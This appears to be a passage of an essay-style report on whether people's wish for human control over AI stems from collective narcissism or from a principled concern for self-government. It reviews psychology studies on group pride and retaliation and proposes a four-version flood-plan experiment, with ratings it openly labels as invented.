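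People can also grant others full moral worth and still refuse to let them govern. In 1905 Norwegians voted almost unanimously to end their union with Sweden, and they didn't need to believe that a Swede's life was worth less than a Norwegian's to do so. Daniel might likewise support laws against mistreating AI systems and also want people to keep the power to reject their decisions. Even if AI systems have interests that entitle them to some say, people could share control without giving it up.

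Questions about banning AI don't measure the wish for human control very well either. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used three statements in favour of bans on advanced AI, including one about the development of sentience, alongside three statements about whether AI is harmful. Someone could support a ban on sentient AI because they think such systems would matter so much morally that it would be wrong to create them and put them to work. Someone else could support it because they fear what the systems might do to people, while thinking the systems would never matter morally at all. We can't infer from either person's support who they think should set taxes once AI systems are good at it.

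The statement about humans ruling over nature is the closest this research comes to the question of who should be in charge. But it is about ruling others, and Daniel only wants people to have a say in their own lives. He could strongly disagree with the statement and still vote against letting AI systems govern.

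## How to tell concern for credit from concern for control

Ruth and Daniel would vote the same way on whether AI systems should govern, but they would probably react differently when someone insults humanity, or when people get the credit for decisions that an AI system made. These are only predictions about AI, based on psychologists' studies of comparable behaviour in nations, universities, political parties and workplaces.

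### Retaliating against the critic

Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and Iskra-Golec (2013), in *Collective Narcissism Moderates the Effect of In-Group Image Threat on Intergroup Hostility*, tested whether collective narcissists retaliate when an outsider criticises their group. In each of four experiments, some participants read criticism of their group and others read praise.

In the first study, 134 Americans read either criticism or praise of the invasion of Iraq, supposedly written by a British exchange student. They then rated from 1 to 6 how much they wanted to confront or oppose British people, and Germans, who had said nothing. After the criticism, each extra point of collective narcissism went with 0.32 points more hostility to the British. After the praise, there was no reliable link. People higher in collective narcissism were also more hostile to Germans (a correlation of .39), but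 the student's criticism did not strengthen that link. So extra hostility to whoever delivered the insult is a better sign of wounded group pride than hostility alone, which is a poor one.

Wanting to oppose a critic is not especially hostile, so the second experiment measured whether 108 Americans wanted to hurt, injure or humiliate people. This time the student called Americans either arrogant and ignorant or friendly and hardworking. Each point of collective narcissism was associated with 0.31 more points of hostility to the British after the insult and 0.07 more after the compliment. The average answer was 1.30 out of 6, so most participants had almost no wish to do these things to anyone.

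In the third experiment, 117 Polish students read a fictional press release saying either that the British disliked Poles because of Polish anti-Semitism around the Second World War, or that they admired Poles for helping Jews. The students then imagined representing Poland in a dispute with British or Austrian chemists over the names of newly discovered elements, which is a quarrel about credit. Among students who read the criticism, those higher in collective narcissism were more willing to use tactics such as deception against the British (0.63 points per point of collective narcissism) but not against the Austrians (−0.03).

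The fourth experiment measured behavior. Eighty students at a Warsaw university judged three teams that were supposedly competing for a research grant. The team from the rival University of Warsaw either praised the participants' university or said that it taught less well and recruited less gifted students. After the insult, students higher in collective narcissism gave that team lower ratings and less money. They did not punish a team from Gdańsk that had made no comment. They also said they felt more personally threatened by the insult, and this largely accounted for their harsher treatment of the team. But they answered the threat question last, so some may have been justifying a low rating they had already given.

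Identifying with the group did not make people retaliate in any of the four experiments. But the samples were small, and some of the main results were only just statistically significant.

Suppose two companies sell AI systems that would take the same decisions away from the same people. One chief executive calls humans mediocre, and the other calls them magnificent. Ruth should be harder on the first company. Daniel should object equally to both, because praising people doesn't give them a say in those decisions.

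Daniel might still have a reason to treat the first company differently, because an executive who despises people may be less likely to listen to them. A harmless critic, like the hermit with his insulting poems, would be a better test. For example, the founder of a chess software company might call human players pathetic without taking any decisions away from them.

### When others can't tell the difference

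People can also feel slighted when others fail to notice who they are. In the first experiment in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, 141 Portuguese adults watched a 90-second video, either of foreigners confusing Portugal with Spain, including Whitney Houston greeting a Lisbon audience with "Hi Spain!", or about the health benefits of turmeric. Three more experiments used similar videos, and the Polish versions showed foreigners mistaking Poland for Russia. All four took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

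| Participants | Collective narcissism after the mistake (1 to 7) | After other videos |
|---|---|---|
| 141 Portuguese | 4.43 | 3.88 |
| 609 Portuguese | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 332 Poles | 4.45 | 4.00 and 4.01 |
| 455 Poles | 4.44 | 4.05 and 4.25 |

In-group satisfaction did not reliably change in three of the experiments. In the largest experiment, it rose from 5.48 to 5.68, as much as collective narcissism did, so the mistake can affect more than the defensive attachment.

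The last experiment also included a video about how similar Poles and Russians are. People who watched it averaged 4.25, which was not reliably different from the 4.05 average after a neutral video about cycle lanes on the border. This experiment can't show that people mind a stranger's mistake more than the similarity itself, because the similarity video may have failed to convince them. Those who watched it did not think Poles and Russians were more alike than those who watched the cycle-lane video did.

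Across the four experiments combined, people who had seen the mistake were also slightly more hostile to the nation that foreigners had confused with theirs (a correlation of .09). The Spaniards and Russians had not made the mistake. So people whose pride is wounded may sometimes turn against a bystander, although in the image-threat experiments they retaliated only against the critic.

The nearest equivalent with AI is a reader who mistakes human writing for a machine's. Suppose a reader tells Ruth that a chatbot obviously wrote her poem. If she then feels that nobody appreciates humans, and becomes angrier with both the reader and AI systems, she is reacting as the Portuguese and Polish participants did. Daniel may be annoyed too, but the mistake should not change his view of who ought to make decisions, because it has not given AI systems any power. This test is fair only when the stakes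 are low. A student whose teacher wrongly accuses her of submitting an AI-written essay could fail her course, so she has good reason to be angry whatever she thinks of humanity.

### Apologies and fellow members

A Polish study separates concern for image from concern for substance more directly. *National narcissism in politics and public understanding of science* (Cislak and Cichocka, 2023) describes how Poles responded after French President Macron encouraged activists to protest against Poland's opposition to the Green Deal, the European Union's climate policy. Those higher in national narcissism were more likely to support a formal diplomatic protest and to demand an apology from the French embassy. Those higher in secure national identity prioritized environmental action, such as a law supporting renewable energy.

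A researcher could offer people a similar choice about AI. Suppose an AI system allocates a town's public housing, and the company that runs it has called the residents too stupid to do the job themselves. Many residents would want both a public apology and the right to appeal against the system's decisions, so the researcher would make them choose one. Ruth should be more tempted by the apology than Daniel is.

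Collective narcissists also seem readier to use other members of their own group. In *Can ingroup love harm the ingroup?*, Cichocka, Cislak and colleagues (2021) asked 181 Polish employees to describe a co-worker and rate statements such as one saying they contacted that person only when they needed something. Employees who were more narcissistic about their organisation treated the co-worker more as a tool. The raw correlation was only .19, but the standardised coefficient was .36 after controlling for satisfaction with belonging to the organisation. Employees who were more satisfied with belonging were less likely to use their co-workers (raw correlation −.16).

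A longer survey began with 557 Polish employees and followed some of them for a year. Collective narcissism predicted using a co-worker six months later, but using a co-worker did not reliably predict later collective narcissism, which fits the idea that the attitude comes first. But many participants dropped out, and the answers about co-workers were not very consistent with one another (.46 to .64 on the usual index). The researchers found a similar link among 214 members of Iceland's Left-Green Movement. The link arose partly because members who were narcissistic about the party more often saw politics as a way to get what they personally wanted.

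In a final study of 579 British employees by Cichocka and colleagues, collective narcissism was more strongly linked to willingness to use members of one's own team than to willingness to use people from other teams. This makes it harder to explain the behaviour as general unpleasantness to outsiders, but the study needs repeating because the researchers had predicted the opposite.

If the same is true of humanity, someone could insist on human authorship without caring much about the humans who do the work. For example, a film studio could put "made entirely by humans" on its posters but dictate every line to its writers. The label might satisfy Ruth, but Daniel would also ask what the writers were allowed to decide. Even "humans should decide humanity's future" is ambiguous, because it could describe a world in which five humans control everything. To learn whether somebody cares about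 control, a researcher should therefore ask *which* humans that person has in mind.

These correlations are too weak to diagnose anyone. People use their colleagues for many reasons, and a ruthless manager may have no feelings about humanity.

### Why a collective narcissist might welcome powerful AI

This report has so far described the defensive person as someone who resists AI, but people high in national narcissism might be delighted if their country built the most powerful AI system in the world. Cislak and Cichocka argue that national narcissism involves enhancing the group's image as well as protecting it. People high in it tend to support politicians who promise to make the nation look greater, and to overestimate their nation's contribution to world history.

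A father may boast that his daughter beats him at chess, because her success reflects well on him. Ruth might likewise come to see a superintelligent system as the greatest thing humans ever made. She could then be happy for it to run the economy, as long as everyone remembered who built it. Daniel would still object, because building the system would not give people a say in what it did afterwards.

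If this is right, opposition to AI authorship of humanity's course does not reliably indicate defensive pride, and some of the proudest people may be among the most eager to hand over control. It would also explain how the same person could be furious at a headline about AI beating doctors and thrilled by one about her country winning the race to build AI.

This is only an inference from how people defend and promote their nations. A simple experiment could test it by announcing the same system, with the same powers, either as humanity's crowning achievement or as having left humanity behind. Collective narcissists should be much more willing to let the system govern after the first announcement. If they reject it equally after both, the prediction is wrong. People like Daniel should react to both announcements in much the same way, unless they suspect that a company that talks about leaving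 humanity behind means it literally.

Part of the evidence on nations counts against a simple version of the prediction, that collective narcissists especially like AI that brings their nation glory. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, 403 Americans read a text praising a new AI model as a product of either American innovation, under the name DiscoveryAI, or Chinese innovation, under the name ZhengheAI. Participants in general had somewhat more trust in the American model's good intentions, but those higher in national narcissism did not favour it any more than others did. They may have seen little glory in a chatbot for education and customer service, and trusting a system is different from being proud of it.

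Everyone in that study then debated the model for three rounds, and it always argued against their initial opinion. Half discussed government surveillance and half discussed whether social media makes people stupid. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whatever participants had read. On average, their opinions moved about 10 points towards its side on a scale from 0 to 100. People higher in national narcissism moved less regardless of the label. The researchers had not expected this link, and it accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences in how far people moved.

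This doesn't look like retaliation, because neither model had criticised the United States, or like defence against a rival nation, because the Chinese label made no difference. To find out whether these people were resisting machines in particular, researchers would need to have a human make the same arguments to some of them. If collective narcissists were just as hard for a human to persuade, the result would not be evidence of a particular resistance to AI.

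### Giving up agency to stay different

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports three experiments with 920 participants, which found that some people treat agency (the ability to think and act) as less important to being human when robots seem to have it. In the first, 240 people either read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had little, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 for those who read about capable robots, 5.20 for those who read about limited ones, and 5.01 for those who read nothing.

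The second experiment, with 350 people, also measured distinctiveness threat. It averaged 5.10 out of 7 after the text about capable robots and 4.09 after the other text, and it partly accounted for the lower ratings of agency. The text did not change how essential people thought feelings, desires and personality were for humans. In the third experiment, the researchers varied the threat itself and again found that it lowered the ratings of agency.

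These participants seem to have kept humans distinct by treating thinking and acting as less distinctively human, while feeling remained as important as before. Threatened people are usually expected to do the opposite and cling to whatever the rival is taking from them. Someone who took the participants' response further might say that machines can make the decisions because loving and grieving are what make us human. She would have protected human distinctiveness by giving up human control, so defending distinctiveness could make people *less* opposed to AI authorship of humanity's course.

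The experiments don't show that anyone went that far. Even after reading about capable robots, people in the first experiment gave an average rating above the midpoint of 4, so on balance they still thought agency was more essential for humans. The question also compared humans with robots. A person who learns that robots can plan may conclude that planning is essential for robots too, without valuing her own plans any less. Nobody asked participants whether they would let AI systems decide anything.

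Daniel doesn't need to claim that only humans can decide, because his reason for wanting people to have a say doesn't depend on it. People can want to keep something that isn't distinctively human, such as breathing.

### A test with four versions of one story

A researcher could separate concern for credit from concern for control by varying the two independently. Suppose residents of a river valley and an AI system both contribute important ideas to a new flood plan, and the final plan is the same in every version of the story. Either the elected council or the AI system makes the final choice. The official announcement celebrates either the residents' ideas or the system's. Both announcements are true, so nobody can object that the wrong party is getting the credit.

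People would rate how acceptable each version is, from 0 to 10. The ratings below are invented to show how the test works.

| Version | Who decides | Who gets the credit | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Humans | Humans | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | Humans | AI | 4 | 8 |
| *c* | AI | Humans | 7 | 3 |
| *d* | AI | AI | 2 | 2 |

The credit effect is how much higher someone's average rating is when humans get the credit. The control effect is how much higher it is when humans decide:

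$$\text{credit effect}=\frac{a+c}{2}-\frac{b+d}{2}\qquad\text{control effect}=\frac{a+b}{2}-\frac{c+d}{2}$$

Ruth's credit effect is 8 − 3 = 5, and her control effect is 6.5 − 4.5 = 2. Daniel's credit effect is 6 − 5 = 1, and his control effect is 8.5 − 2.5 = 6.

Ruth and Daniel give identical ratings to versions *a* and *d*. An ordinary survey question about whether humans or AI should be in charge amounts to roughly this comparison. It can't show whether someone cares about credit or control, because the difference between *a* and *d* is always the sum of the two effects (7 for both Ruth and Daniel). Comparing the middle versions does show this, because *c* minus *b* equals the credit effect minus the control effect, which is 3 for Ruth and −5 for Daniel. A researcher with room for only one question could ask whether people would rather have humans decide and AI get the praise, or the other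 way round.

Comparing Ruth's credit effect with her own control effect could mislead the researcher. An announcement is minor compared with the power to choose a flood plan, so most people may have a larger control effect than credit effect whatever their attachment. It is safer to compare Ruth's credit effect with other people's. Some people may also care about credit for practical reasons, such as expecting the council to give the next decision to whoever was praised for this one. A large control effect doesn't prove that someone is secure either, since a person can want power for her own side out of resentment. The researcher would therefore also need a separate measure of collective narcissism about humanity, such as the draft statements about recognition.

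### Which results would count against each view

If people who score low on collective narcissism about humanity still show a large control effect, that would be strong evidence against the view that resistance to AI authorship is just defensive pride. An effect close to zero would be strong evidence for that view, and would mean that Daniel is very unusual.

Even if people like Daniel exist, the case for selective debunking would be weak if collective narcissists cared no more about credit than anyone else, because the supposed difference between the two attachments would then not affect what people want from AI. The researchers could also have some participants read an insult to humanity before they rate the flood plans. The insult should increase the credit effect among collective narcissists and barely change secure people's ratings. If it increased secure people's control effect just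 as much, their attachment would seem to depend more on recognition than the theory implies.

Those who think both attachments are debunked need a cause that also explains Daniel's wish for control. To test whether that cause is tribalism, researchers could move the flood plan to the distant planet from the earlier thought experiment and have wiser humans offer to decide for its inhabitants. If participants are as keen for the aliens to decide for themselves as they were for humans to do so in the original case, tribalism probably isn't the main cause of their wish, though some other unreliable cause might be.

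Ratings could show whether the reasons for human authorship influence people, but they couldn't refute the view that neither attachment is debunked, because that view is about whether there are good reasons. If participants want human control because people can correct mistakes, the control effect should shrink when residents in the story can appeal against the AI system's choice and reverse it. If the effect stays the same, these participants probably don't want control for that reason, though the reason may still be a good one.

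The study would have to be fairly large. *The persuasive power of large language models* gives 394 as the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect that depends on how narcissistic people are. The first image-threat experiment had about a third as many.

### Whether people can test themselves

Ruth's answer might not be reliable if we simply asked her whether she wants credit or control. *Missing a beam in thine own eye* (Baba, Cichocka and Cislak, 2023) reports three experiments with 473 participants on how people see collective narcissism in others. Participants read about a member of their nation who was narcissistic about it, securely attached to it or not very attached to it, then predicted how well people like that would get on with one another and with outsiders. They expected the most hostility to outsiders, and the worst relations within the nation,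 from the narcissistic person. But participants who were high in collective narcissism themselves were less likely to expect these harms.

Baba and colleagues interpret this as bias in favour of people like oneself. Collective narcissists might also be partly right, since many of them have presumably never harmed anyone, and the average links between collective narcissism and bad behaviour are often modest. In either case, a description of collective narcissism may not work as a warning, because Ruth could recognise herself in it and think it describes a person with proper self-respect.

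The four flood plans have an advantage because Ruth only has to rate each one, and someone else can calculate the effects. If she sees all four together, though, she will probably notice what the researcher is varying and may adjust her answers to look consistent. She would be less likely to notice if she rated them several weeks apart, mixed in with stories about other things. A friend who has heard her complain about the headlines could also write down in advance which of the two middle versions Ruth would prefer. If Ruth is sure that she cares only about control but her friend has written down *c*, they can discuss why they disagree.
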